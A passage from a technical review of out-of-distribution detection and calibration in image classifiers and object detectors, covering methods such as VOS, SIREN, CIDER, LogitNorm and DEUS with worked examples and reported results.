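The best margins for CIFAR-10 were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. With these margins, the CIFAR-10 photograph at −11.19 would incur a penalty of 139, while the house number at −7.11 would incur only 4.5 if it were a training outlier. The loss therefore acts mostly to lower the energy of known images.

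Liu and colleagues compared this loss with outlier exposure, using the same outliers and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 3.3% with this loss and 8.5% with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, it was 47.6% and 58.1%. Fine-tuning with this loss lowered the original classifier's error rate from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned each model only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

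### VOS: synthetic outliers in feature space

Outliers are harder to collect for detectors because one photograph can contain both known and unknown objects. Someone has to find suitable images and check that no known class is among the outliers. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoided this by generating feature vectors instead of images. VOS stands for "virtual outlier synthesis". In Faster R-CNN, it uses the features just before the layer that outputs the class logits:

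1. For each known class, VOS keeps a queue of features from recent training objects, up to 1,000 per class for PASCAL VOC.
2. It computes the mean μₖ of each queue and a single covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Each class then has a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and the same shape.
3. It draws 10,000 samples from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a synthetic outlier.
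4. The detector's last layer turns real and synthetic features into class logits, from which VOS computes the energy E = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(zₖ). The weights wₖ are learned, because some classes are much more common than others.
5. A small network φ turns the energy into a single number, and a logistic loss trains the detector to separate real features from synthetic ones.

For a real feature x and a synthetic feature v, the loss is

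L = −log σ(−φ(E(x))) − log σ(φ(E(v)))

where σ is the sigmoid. Du and colleagues add 0.1 times this loss to the detector's ordinary loss. At test time, σ(−φ(E)) is the score for a known object, and the detector rejects boxes that score below a threshold.

Suppose φ(E) = E + 3, and the two energies are −5.02 for a real dog and −1.86 for a synthetic outlier. The scores are then 0.88 and 0.24, and the loss is 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40. If φ always rises with energy, as it does here, the final score ranks boxes the same way the energy does. Any improvement in AUROC then comes from the changed detector and the weights wₖ, not from φ.

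The synthetic outliers lie close to ordinary samples. The features have 1,024 dimensions, and in that many dimensions almost all samples from a Gaussian lie about 32 standard deviations from its centre. The least likely of 10,000 samples lies at about 34.7, only 8% farther out.

### How well VOS separated unknown objects

Du and colleagues trained detectors on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC or the ten traffic classes of BDD100K. They took the unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages, another large photograph collection, after manually checking for images that contained known classes. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage for COCO first and OpenImages second. AP is for the known classes. CSI is a training-time method that compares rotated copies of images and uses no outliers.

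| Known classes | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Softmax confidence | 71.0 / 73.1 | 83.5 / 81.9 | 48.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | Energy, no retraining | 56.9 / 58.7 | 83.7 / 83.0 | 48.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | CSI | 59.9 / 57.4 | 81.8 / 83.0 | 48.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | VOS | 47.5 / 51.3 | 88.7 / 85.2 | 48.9 |
| BDD100K | Softmax confidence | 80.9 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 77.4 | 31.2 |
| BDD100K | Energy, no retraining | 60.1 / 55.0 | 77.5 / 79.6 | 31.2 |
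| BDD100K | CSI | 47.1 / 37.1 | 84.1 / 88.0 | 30.6 |
| BDD100K | VOS | 44.3 / 35.5 | 86.9 / 88.5 | 31.3 |

VOS had the best results in every column without lowering AP. However, its FPR95 on BDD100K was only 2.8 and 1.6 points lower than CSI's, and VOS varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. At an FPR95 of 47.5%, almost half of the boxes on unknown objects still pass as known.

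These FPR95 and AUROC figures cover only the boxes that the detector output, so they exclude unknown objects that it treated as background. Du and colleagues say that finding such objects is not the aim of VOS, although it increased the number of boxes on unknown objects by 25% on BDD100K.

### Which outliers help, and when to add them

Du and colleagues also trained the PASCAL VOC detector with other kinds of outliers and tested it on COCO:

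| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Random Gaussian noise in place of features | 86.0 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7 |
| None (energy score without retraining) | 83.7 |
| Candidate boxes with high background probability | 77.3 |
| Features of known objects with added noise | 68.0 |
| Randomly chosen background candidates | 66.0 |
| Pixel mixtures of known objects | 64.0 |

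The outliers in the four lowest rows give worse results than using none. Du and colleagues attribute the failure of the background candidates to their closeness to known objects. For example, a box around half a dog may count as background, and using it as an outlier trains the detector to reject dogs. Random noise achieved nearly half of VOS's improvement over the energy score, so careful placement of the outliers accounts for only part of the gain.

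Training with real outliers worked slightly better than training with synthetic ones. Outlier exposure on images from OpenImages achieved an AUROC of 90.2% on COCO. VOS came within 1.5 points of this without additional images.

The form of the loss also mattered. When Du and colleagues treated synthetic outliers as an extra class, FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3% and AP fell from 48.9 to 47.0. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared penalty of Liu and colleagues raised FPR95 only from 47.5% to 49.8% on PASCAL VOC, but from 44.3% to 54.3% on BDD100K.

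They recommend starting synthesis late, once the features of each class have formed a cluster that a Gaussian can describe. In a run of 18,000 training steps, starting at step 2,000 gave an AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 83.4% at step 12,000 and 82.7% at step 16,000. They used step 12,000, although FPR95 was lower at step 10,000 (49.6%, compared with 54.7% at step 12,000).

Keeping only the least likely sample for each class gave an AUROC of 83.4%, while keeping the ten least likely gave 74.3%. Du and colleagues interpret this as evidence for choosing outliers from the region of lowest likelihood. But of 10,000 samples, the least likely should lie about 34.7 standard deviations from the centre and the tenth least likely about 34.2, so the larger number of outliers may have done more harm than their position. Giving the outlier loss too much weight made results worse. With a weight of 0.5 instead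 of 0.1, FPR95 was 99.3% and AP fell to 36.4.

A more serious limitation is that Du and colleagues tested starting time, outlier selection and loss weight using PASCAL VOC images with added speckle noise as the "unknown" data. The noise does not change an object's class, so these tests measured the response to domain shift. The best settings for real unknown objects could be different.

### Outliers from videos, image generators and unlabelled clusters

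STUD (Du et al., 2022) uses videos as its source of information about unknown objects. Video frames show real objects in real scenes, while synthetic features may not represent either. But the frames include only objects that the camera recorded, and some of these may belong to known classes.

Image generators have improved since the GAN experiments. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes Dream-OOD, which samples outliers in a feature space linked to text and turns them into images with a diffusion model. A developer can inspect these images, remove mistakes and train the whole network on the rest, which isn't possible with synthetic features because they have no images behind them. The main tests used the classification datasets ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a fox among other objects in a street scene.

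*Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus et al., 2024) removes the need for class labels. The detector learns to find objects of any kind without classifying them. Before each pass through the training data, a clustering algorithm groups the features of the training objects. The method then generates outliers from these groups, as VOS does from classes.

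They measured recall on unknown objects, which, unlike FPR95, accounts for objects the detector missed. They averaged it over several IoU thresholds, with up to 100 boxes per image. On the PASCAL VOC test, VOS had a recall of 20.6%, compared with 17.8% for the best class-free variant. But on BDD100K, the class-free approach reached 15.9%, compared with 10.5% for the best of three class-based methods, one of which was VOS.

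The gap was far wider on other kinds of images. In X-ray scans of luggage with firearms as the unknown class, recall was 0.1% for VOS and 35.3% for the class-free method. In thermal images with vehicles as the unknown class, the figures were 0% and 18.2%. A detector trained only on known classes may ignore everything that looks very different from them, and VOS can't score an object that the detector never finds. However, the class-free method reduced recall on known objects from 63.6% to 55.2% for the X-ray images and from 52.5% to 17.8% for the thermal ones.

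Isaac-Medina and colleagues also report other researchers' objection to VOS that a sample unlikely for one class may be typical of another. For example, an unlikely "dog" feature could resemble cat features, and VOS would then train the detector to treat cats as unknown. The researchers who raised this objection replaced the separate Gaussians with a normalising flow, a reversible network that maps the features of all classes into one common distribution, and drew the outliers from that distribution.

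### Two energies for open-world detection

In open-world object detection, the detector has to label unfamiliar objects "unknown" and learn some of them as new classes once somebody labels them. Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, argue that low evidence for the known classes is not enough to distinguish an unknown object from background, which also gives low evidence. Their method, DEUS, therefore computes a second energy for unknown objects.

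It starts from 128 fixed vectors, arranged so that every pair is at the same angle, slightly more than 90 degrees. Half of them represent known objects and half represent unknown ones. For a candidate box with feature f, the two scores are

s_known = log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ · f) and s_unknown = log Σᵢ exp(bᵢ · f)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the 64 vectors of each half. Each score is a negative energy. With Δ = s_unknown − s_known and a margin m, the loss is max(0, m + Δ)² for a known object and max(0, m − Δ)² for an example of an unknown one. Suppose s_known is 5.0, s_unknown is 4.2 and m is 1. Δ is then −0.8, so the loss is 0.04 if the object is known and 3.24 if it is meant to be unknown. A second loss trains background boxes to score low on both.

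The examples of unknown objects, called pseudo-unknowns, are candidate boxes that match no labelled object but that the detector selects as likely objects. A similar approach, using background candidates, worked badly for VOS. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods of this kind often selected background or parts of known objects, and they filter the boxes to reduce these errors.

At test time, DEUS first sets each box's "unknown" logit to the negative energy of its known-class logits. This value is always at least as high as the highest known logit, so it can indicate that the box contains an object, but not whether the object is known. DEUS then raises or lowers the logit depending on how the box's Δ compares with those of the other boxes in the image.

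On a benchmark that starts with 20 known classes, DEUS found 65.1% of the unknown objects, compared with 36.8% for the same detector without the two energies. AP on known classes was 66.2 with the energies and 66.0 without them. In satellite and aerial images, recall on unknown objects rose from 23.7% with the base detector to 58.1% with DEUS. Training took 6.2% longer.

The results are hard to compare with those of VOS because Heo and colleagues report neither FPR95 nor AUROC. Recall doesn't fall if a detector labels patches of road or sky "unknown". AP on the known classes shows that DEUS didn't lose accuracy on them, but not how many of the "unknown" boxes contained an object.

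### When the unknown object looks like a known one

All these methods assume that the outliers used in training resemble the unknown objects that appear after training, at least in the features that distinguish both from known classes. VOS assumes that unknown objects lie outside the clusters of known classes, while DEUS assumes that they resemble objects that were present but unlabelled in the training images.

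To see what happens if the assumption fails, suppose features have only two dimensions and dogs form a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The least likely of 10,000 samples lies about 4.3 from the centre, so VOS places its outliers there. Foxes form a tighter cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred only 1 away from the dogs' centre.

If the score falls with distance from the dogs' centre, a threshold that keeps 95% of dogs lies at a distance of 2.45, and more than 99% of foxes are inside it. AUROC is 0.46, slightly worse than chance, because foxes are on average a little closer to the centre than dogs. Outliers at a distance of 4.3 do not correct this. The other half of the VOS loss reinforces the error because it raises the score in the region that dogs and foxes share.

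Results from Du and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real detectors. They tested the Mahalanobis distance, a post-hoc score that measures how far a feature lies from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the classes. It uses the same kind of Gaussians as VOS and should find unknown objects if they lie outside the known clusters. With COCO objects as the unknowns, its AUROC was 84.9% on BDD100K but only 59.3% on PASCAL VOC. Many unknown objects were apparently no farther from the PASCAL VOC clusters than known objects were, though training with VOS may have moved them.

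Training on real photographs of foxes could help more than training on synthetic features, because the backbone would learn features that distinguish foxes from dogs, but it requires knowing in advance that foxes are likely to appear. Hendrycks and colleagues found that giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest unknown images but slightly worsened detection of simple noise. Heo and colleagues list the overlap in meaning between known and unknown objects as an unsolved problem for DEUS. If a detector's features are the same for foxes and dogs, no score computed from them can separate the two. Training then has to change the features, as methods such as SIREN aim to do.

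## Training objectives that shape the feature space

A detector trained on dogs and cars has to keep information that tells a dog from a car, such as legs or fur, but training does not require it to keep the shape of the tail, which might tell a dog from a fox. Its features can therefore separate the known classes almost perfectly and still contain little information that distinguishes unknown objects from known ones.

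The softmax in a classifier's last layer uses only the differences between logits, so with C options the probabilities depend on at most C − 1 directions in feature space. For Faster R-CNN with 20 classes and background, that is at most 20 directions in the 1,024-dimensional space where VOS places its synthetic outliers. The classification loss doesn't reward the network for keeping information in the other directions, though ordinary training doesn't necessarily erase it.

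The methods below train features for compactness, which means that the features of one class lie close together, and dispersion, which means that different classes lie far apart. Together they leave empty space around each class. The hope is that unknown objects fall into this space, but neither property guarantees it, because both concern only the known classes.

### SIREN: a cluster on a sphere for each class

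SIREN is a training-time method for detectors that Du, Gozum, Ming and Li published in 2022. They had noticed that Deformable DETR's features form irregular shapes that Gaussians fit badly. The Mahalanobis distance, which assumes Gaussians, had an AUROC of about 50% on this detector, no better than chance. SIREN trains the features to follow a simple distribution that a test score can then use:

1. A small two-layer network projects the 256 features of each object to d numbers. Du used d = 16 for PASCAL VOC and d = 64 for BDD100K.
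2. SIREN divides these numbers by the length of their vector, so each object becomes a point r on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Each class c has a prototype μ_c, which is also a point on the sphere, and a concentration κ_c. Together they define a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on a sphere. Its density is p_c(r) = Z(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_c · r), where Z makes the total probability 1 and μ_c · r is the cosine of the angle between object and prototype. A κ of 0 spreads the class evenly over the sphere, and a large κ describes a tight cluster.
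4. During training, each prototype moves slightly towards new features of its class: μ_c becomes 0.95 μ_c + 0.05 r, rescaled to length 1.
5. For an object of class y, the loss is

L = −log [ p_y(r) / Σⱼ pⱼ(r) ].

The training loss is the detector's ordinary loss plus 1.5 times the average of L. Each class's concentration starts at 10 and is trained along with the network's weights.

Using only a feature's direction also removes a bias towards common classes. *MARVEL* (2026), which uses vMF distributions for classifiers with very uneven class sizes, notes that a feature's length often correlates with how common its class is.

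At test time, Du compares two scores. The vMF score is the object's highest density under any class, max_c p_c(r). The nearest-neighbour score is the negative of the distance from r to the tenth-closest training feature, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the clusters.

With d = 2, the sphere is a circle and Z(κ) = 1/(2π I₀(κ)), where I₀ is a modified Bessel function. Suppose the dog prototype is at 0° and the car prototype is at 90°. Dogs vary a lot, so their κ is 4, while cars look more alike, so their κ is 20.

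| Object | Angle | Dog density | Car density | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 30° | 0.45 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Unusual dog | 60° | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Fox | 20° | 0.60 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Traffic cone | 225° | 0.0008 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

The unusual dog has a loss of 0.77. If both classes had a κ of 4, its loss would be 1.67, because it is closer to the car prototype. The learned concentrations assign more of the circle to the broader class.

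The test score uses densities because an unknown object can still have a high class probability. The traffic cone's probability of being a dog rather than a car is 1.00, but its vMF score is only 0.0008, far below either dog's. If its tenth-nearest training feature is 60° away, its nearest-neighbour score is −1.0, compared with almost 0 for an object in the middle of a cluster. But the fox has a higher vMF score than the ordinary dog, so no threshold on that score could reject the fox and keep the dog.

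Du derives the loss by maximizing the likelihood of the label given the feature, not the likelihood of the feature itself. A training example of a dog whose feature lies at 225° would have a loss close to 0, even though its density is only 0.0008. The loss can therefore be low while the vMF distributions describe the classes poorly, which may be one reason why the nearest-neighbour score did better in Du's tests.

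### SIREN's results

The table shows results for Deformable DETR in per cent, first with unknown objects from COCO and then with unknown objects from OpenImages. AP is for the known classes.

| Known classes | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Nearest neighbour, no retraining | 91.8 / 91.4 | 62.2 / 59.6 | 60.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | VOS | 97.5 / 97.1 | 54.4 / 52.8 | 60.3 |
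| PASCAL VOC | SIREN, vMF score | 75.5 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 71.1 | 60.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | SIREN, nearest neighbour | 64.8 / 66.0 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 60.8 |
| BDD100K | Nearest neighbour, no retraining | 64.8 / 61.1 | 80.9 / 79.6 | 31.3 |
| BDD100K | VOS | 76.4 / 72.6 | 77.3 / 76.6 | 31.0 |
| BDD100K | SIREN, vMF score | 67.5 / 66.3 | 80.1 / 79.8 | 31.3 |
| BDD100K | SIREN, nearest neighbour | 54.0 / 47.3 | 86.6 / 89.0 | 31.3 |

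Training with SIREN raised the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score by about 16 points on PASCAL VOC and by 6 to 9 points on BDD100K, without lowering AP. These gains are much larger than the variation over three training runs. But on PASCAL VOC, about two thirds of the boxes on unknown objects still passed as known. On BDD100K, SIREN's vMF score was no better than nearest-neighbour distance in a detector trained without SIREN. VOS, which depends on Gaussian clusters, did badly on this detector.

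SIREN helped less where the original features were already good. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, it raised the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 87.1% to 89.7% and from 84.5% to 88.8%. The vMF score reached only 85.4% and 82.8%. Training with SIREN took 2.1 hours, the same as for the ordinary detector, compared with 4.3 hours for VOS.

The learned concentrations contributed little. With COCO as the unknown data, AUROC was 78.2% with learned values and 77.7% with a fixed κ of 10. The number of dimensions mattered more. Results were stable between 16 and 64 dimensions, but the projection lost too much information with only eight, and training became unstable with too many. Replacing the two-layer projection with a linear one cut the AUROC of the vMF score from 76.1% to 71.7%, although it barely affected the nearest-neighbour score on the same data.

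### CIDER: a separate term for the gaps

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that tight clusters are not enough and that the gaps between classes need a loss of their own. Their method for image classifiers, CIDER, has two terms:

L_comp = −log [ exp(μ_y · r / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · r / τ) ], averaged over images

L_dis = (1/C) Σᵢ log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ exp(μᵢ · μⱼ / τ) ], where the inner sum runs over all classes j except i

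The total loss is L_dis + 2 L_comp. The compactness term is SIREN's loss with the same fixed concentration, κ = 1/τ, for every class. Ming and colleagues set τ to 0.1, so κ is 10.

The compactness term already pushes classes apart to some extent, because it compares each feature with the prototypes of the other classes. If the dog prototype is at 0° and the car prototype at 90°, the loss for a dog feature is lowest at −45°, on the far side of the dog prototype from the cars. But this push soon weakens, because a dog feature exactly on its prototype already has a loss of only 0.00005, which a wider gap can barely reduce. The dispersion term keeps favoring wider gaps even after classification has become easy. With two classes, it is ten times the cosine of the angle between the prototypes, so it falls from 5 at 60° to 0 at 90° and −10 at 180°.

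Ming and colleagues measured both properties on CIFAR-10. They use separability to measure how much farther unknown images lie from the nearest prototype than known images do. The older supervised contrastive loss pulls images of one class together and pushes other images away.

| Training loss | Angle between prototypes | Angle of features to their own prototype | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
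| Log loss | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

Compared with the contrastive loss, CIDER barely tightened the clusters but moved their prototypes 12° farther apart, towards the maximum of 96.4° for ten equally spaced classes. Separability rose by about 13°, which supports the case for dispersion. Switching from the log loss to the contrastive loss raised separability more, by 18°, although it moved the prototypes only 8° farther apart. Compactness and dispersion therefore don't account for everything that makes unknown images easier to detect.

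With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and a nearest-neighbour score, replacing the contrastive loss with CIDER lowered average FPR95 from 60.2% to 46.9% but raised average AUROC only from 86.1% to 87.7%. Removing CIDER's dispersion term lowered average AUROC to 85.7% and barely changed classification accuracy, which went from 75.4% to 75.2%. The dispersion term had opposite effects on two collections of scenes, raising AUROC from 85.8% to 96.3% on LSUN and lowering it from 79.6% to 73.4% on Places365.

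Ming and colleagues illustrate the benefit of wide gaps with a fox that lies between the "cat" and "dog" clusters. If the prototypes are 60° apart and κ is 10, the density at a fox halfway between them is 26% of the density at a prototype. Moving the prototypes 90° apart reduces this to 5% if the fox stays halfway between them. But if the network places the fox 10° from the dog prototype, the density is 86% of that at a prototype, regardless of how far away the cat prototype is.

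### LogitNorm: training on direction alone

SIREN and CIDER ignore the length of a feature vector. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, applied the same idea to a classifier's logits. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can keep lowering its log loss just by making the logit vector longer. For example, logits of (2, 1) give the first class a softmax confidence of 0.73, and logits of (20, 10) give it more than 0.999, although both vectors have the same direction and become (0.89, 0.45) when divided by their lengths.

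LogitNorm removes this option by computing the log loss from

f / (τ ‖f‖)

where f is the vector of logits, ‖f‖ its length and τ a constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Only a change of direction can now lower the loss. At test time, the classifier applies the softmax to the original logits, whose lengths are free to differ.

With softmax confidence as the score, LogitNorm lowered average FPR95 from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. The energy score alone achieved part of this gain without retraining, with an FPR95 of 26.8% on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm hardly changed accuracy, which went from 75.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100.

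The improvement came from a difference in logit length between known and unknown images. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average length was 12.8 for known images and 10.9 for unknown images of house numbers. After training with LogitNorm, the averages were 1.48 and 0.49. Wei and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on logit length to the ordinary loss. This shortened the logits for both kinds of image, to 1.90 and 1.74, and AUROC fell from 91.6% to 73.3%. Their analysis explains why ordinary training lengthens the logits, but not why LogitNorm makes them so much shorter for unknown images than for known ones, since length cancels out of the LogitNorm loss.

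Short logits also make the classifier underconfident. On CIFAR-10, calibration error rose from 3.2% to 67.0%. Accuracy was 94.7%, which implies an average confidence of about 28%. Temperature scaling then reduced the error to 0.4%, slightly below the 0.7% reached with ordinary training and temperature scaling.

LogitNorm's benefit may depend on the network. It lowered FPR95 only from 83.1% to 78.4% in Ming and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, which used a different architecture and a slightly different set of unknown images.

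Both groups tested classifiers with a softmax, and the formula doesn't carry over directly to detectors with separate sigmoids. For a background box, every class logit should be strongly negative. But with 80 classes and a τ of 0.04, the normalised logits can't all be below −2.8 at once, so during training at least one class would always have a confidence of about 0.06 or more. That minimum is high for a detector that scores 100,000 mostly empty candidates.

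### When compression removes the evidence

Training that makes known classes more compact can make unknown objects easier or harder to detect, depending on how close it also moves them to the known classes. Suppose dogs are a known class whose features vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and foxes are unknown and lie at a distance of 2 along it. If training shrinks the dogs' spread to 0.5 and the foxes' distance to 1.5, the foxes are now 3 standard deviations away instead of 2 and are easier to detect. If the same training shrinks the foxes' distance to 0.1, they are only 0.2 standard deviations away, and no threshold along this direction can separate them from dogs. The dogs are equally compact in both cases, so a developer who measures compactness only on known classes can't distinguish the two.

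Ordinary training can make the features of each class extremely compact without any extra loss term, an effect called neural collapse. *BootOOD* (2025) describes several changes that occur together late in training: the features of each class converge to their mean, the class means move to equal angles from each other, and the weights of the last layer line up with those means. Ten collapsed classes span only nine dimensions. Because collapse describes the training images of known classes, it does not determine where the features of an unknown object, such as a fox, will fall, so its effect on unknown objects has to be tested.

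The evidence is mixed on whether neural collapse helps or harms OOD detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that stronger collapse in a layer improved OOD detection but made that layer's features generalise less well to new data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which features close to collapse made unknown inputs harder to separate, and reports that the loss of dimensions is especially severe when all training images come from a single domain. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression causes classifiers to miss unknown inputs with simple geometric structure.

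Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested compression directly with CenterLoss, an auxiliary loss that pulls each feature towards the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with CenterLoss had slightly higher accuracy than the one without it (93.4% versus 93.1%) but a lower average AUROC (93.7% versus 94.8%). Ray concludes that over-tight clusters harm detection. But the 1.2-point difference in AUROC comes from one run of each version, and five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

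Ray's test also left out unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones, for which lost information should matter most. The unknown images were house numbers, random noise and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, such as flowers and household items, chosen to have no close relative in CIFAR-10. This selection excluded CIFAR-100's foxes, which resemble the dogs and cats in CIFAR-10.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 post-hoc scores to 56 classifiers that share one architecture and one set of training images but differ in how they were trained. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard training recipe. Beyond that it tended to decline, but only very weakly (rank correlation −0.08), and some scores showed no decline. Some of the more accurate classifiers came from heavily regularised recipes, such as ones that blend pairs of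 training images. Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes compressed the features and increased the overlap between known and unknown images.

These results are compatible if compression helps in one part of a network and hurts in another. Harun and colleagues conclude that a single feature space can't serve both detection and generalisation. They control the degree of collapse layer by layer, using an entropy term to keep features varied and a fixed projection with equally spaced directions to enforce collapse. SIREN has a similar structure, since it forms its clusters in a projection beside the classifier, which still uses all 256 features. This may be why AP did not fall. But the gradient of SIREN's loss also reaches the shared features, and its test scores use only the 16 or 64 projected numbers, so anything the projection discards can't affect those scores.

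Other designs reserve part of the representation for unknown objects. *BootOOD* detects unknowns with a separate output that uses the length of the features, which leaves their direction to the classifier. The detector underlying DEUS, the open-world method of Heo and colleagues, similarly computes objectness from the length of a box's feature vector and class logits from its direction. DEUS also reserves directions for unknown objects, so its training rewards preserving features that the known classes don't need, as long as its pseudo-unknowns have those features.

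A developer with some labelled fox pictures can check whether the detector's features still distinguish foxes from dogs by freezing the detector and training a small classifier on those features to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, the features still hold the difference, and a better score might use it. If it fails, but a classifier trained on features from an earlier layer succeeds, the later layers have discarded the difference, and making the final clusters tighter won't restore it.

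## Calibration during training compared with calibration afterwards

To use a calibration loss, a developer has to retrain the detector and may lose some accuracy. Correcting the confidences of a finished detector takes only some labelled images and a short fitting step. A calibration loss is therefore worth using only if it achieves something that a later correction can't.

The argument that it does has four premises:

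- A correction needs labelled images that the detector hasn't trained on, and such images are scarce.
- Temperature scaling, the usual correction, adjusts a single number, which is too little to repair a detector.
- Training adjusts all of the network's weights, so it can do more than a function applied to the finished confidences.
- A detector that learned calibration during training stays better calibrated under domain shift, while a correction fitted in clear weather fails in fog.

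Kuzucu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, and their results contradict much of this argument.

### Three ways to correct a confidence

Temperature scaling converts a confidence p back into its logit, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and divides the logit by a temperature T:

p′ = σ(z / T)

where σ is the sigmoid. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a confidence of 0.1 becomes 0.25. A confidence of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidences above 0.5 and raises those below it. If a detector is overconfident at both 0.9 and 0.2, no temperature can correct both.

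Platt scaling adds a shift:

p′ = σ(a × z + b)

The slope a can't be negative, so the boxes keep their order. A slope of 0.7 and a shift of −0.5 change the logit of a 0.9 confidence from 2.20 to 1.04, so the corrected confidence is 0.74. The same correction lowers 0.5 to 0.38 and 0.2 to 0.19.

Isotonic regression finds the function closest to the observed results in squared error among all functions that never decrease, without assuming a formula. Suppose four boxes have confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and IoUs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The IoU drops from the second box to the third, but the function can't decrease, so both boxes get their average IoU of 0.5. The four confidences become 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, but with few boxes it also fits chance variation.

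### Fitting a correction to a detector

Kuzucu and colleagues split COCO's validation images into 2,500 for fitting and 2,500 for testing. They fitted their corrections in three steps:

1. For each class, they chose the confidence threshold with the lowest LRP error and dropped the boxes below it. Otherwise, the many low-scoring boxes would dominate the fit.
2. They fitted a separate correction for each class to the remaining boxes, with the IoU of each box as the target.
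3. They chose a second threshold for the corrected confidences, again by LRP error. This threshold decides which boxes the detector finally outputs.

For Platt scaling, the loss for one box is

L = −[IoU × log p′ + (1 − IoU) × log(1 − p′)]

For boxes that share a confidence, the average loss is lowest when p′ equals their mean IoU, which is also what LaECE0 requires. To target D-ECE instead, they replaced the IoU with 1 for correct boxes and 0 for wrong ones, and fitted a single correction for all classes, using only the boxes with a confidence above 0.30.

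They compared these corrections with five training-time methods, all on Deformable DETR. For COCO, they used the weights released by the methods' developers. The table gives calibration errors in per cent. "Own threshold" means that each detector used the operating threshold that worked best for it on the fitting images. Platt scaling and isotonic regression targeted D-ECE in the first two columns and overlap in the third.

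| Method | D-ECE, threshold 0.30 | D-ECE, own threshold | LaECE0, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
| MbLS | 15.6 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| MDCA | 12.2 | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Platt scaling | 0.9 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The first column roughly reproduces the gains that Munir and colleagues reported for BPC and Cal-DETR, so the re-test did not put these methods at a disadvantage. But both corrections reduced D-ECE far more. On LaECE0, MDCA and TCD were slightly worse than no calibration method. AP was between 43.6 and 44.4 in every case.

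The corrections had an advantage in this comparison because Kuzucu and colleagues fitted them to the same target that they then measured. When they fitted isotonic regression for LaECE but measured D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30, the error was 10.2%, worse than for BPC or Cal-DETR. A user of a post-hoc correction therefore has to decide first what the confidence should mean, but can easily change this later by refitting the correction, without retraining the detector.

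### How much held-out data a correction needs

The results of post-hoc calibration depend heavily on which images it is fitted on. Earlier papers fitted temperature scaling for COCO detectors on images from Objects365, a different dataset. Kuzucu and colleagues did the same with isotonic regression and got a D-ECE of 14.2%, worse than the uncorrected detector's 12.8%. When they fitted it on COCO images, the D-ECE was 1.3%. The earlier papers had therefore compared post-hoc calibration under domain shift with training-time calibration without it.

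A small number of images can be enough to fit a calibrator if they match the test data. For Cityscapes, Kuzucu and colleagues had only 250 images for fitting, with about 21 labelled objects each. Isotonic regression still lowered LaECE0 from 20.3% to 9.0%, and Platt scaling to 9.6%.

Zhang and Su's study of detecting tiny people in infrared images supports the same conclusion. They fitted isotonic regression on 290 validation images, and then on the test images themselves, which isn't possible in practice but shows the best result the method could achieve. Fitting it on the test images reduced the average gap between confidence and IoU by only about 0.1 percentage points more than fitting it on the validation images. The task had a single class, so all the boxes contributed to one correction.

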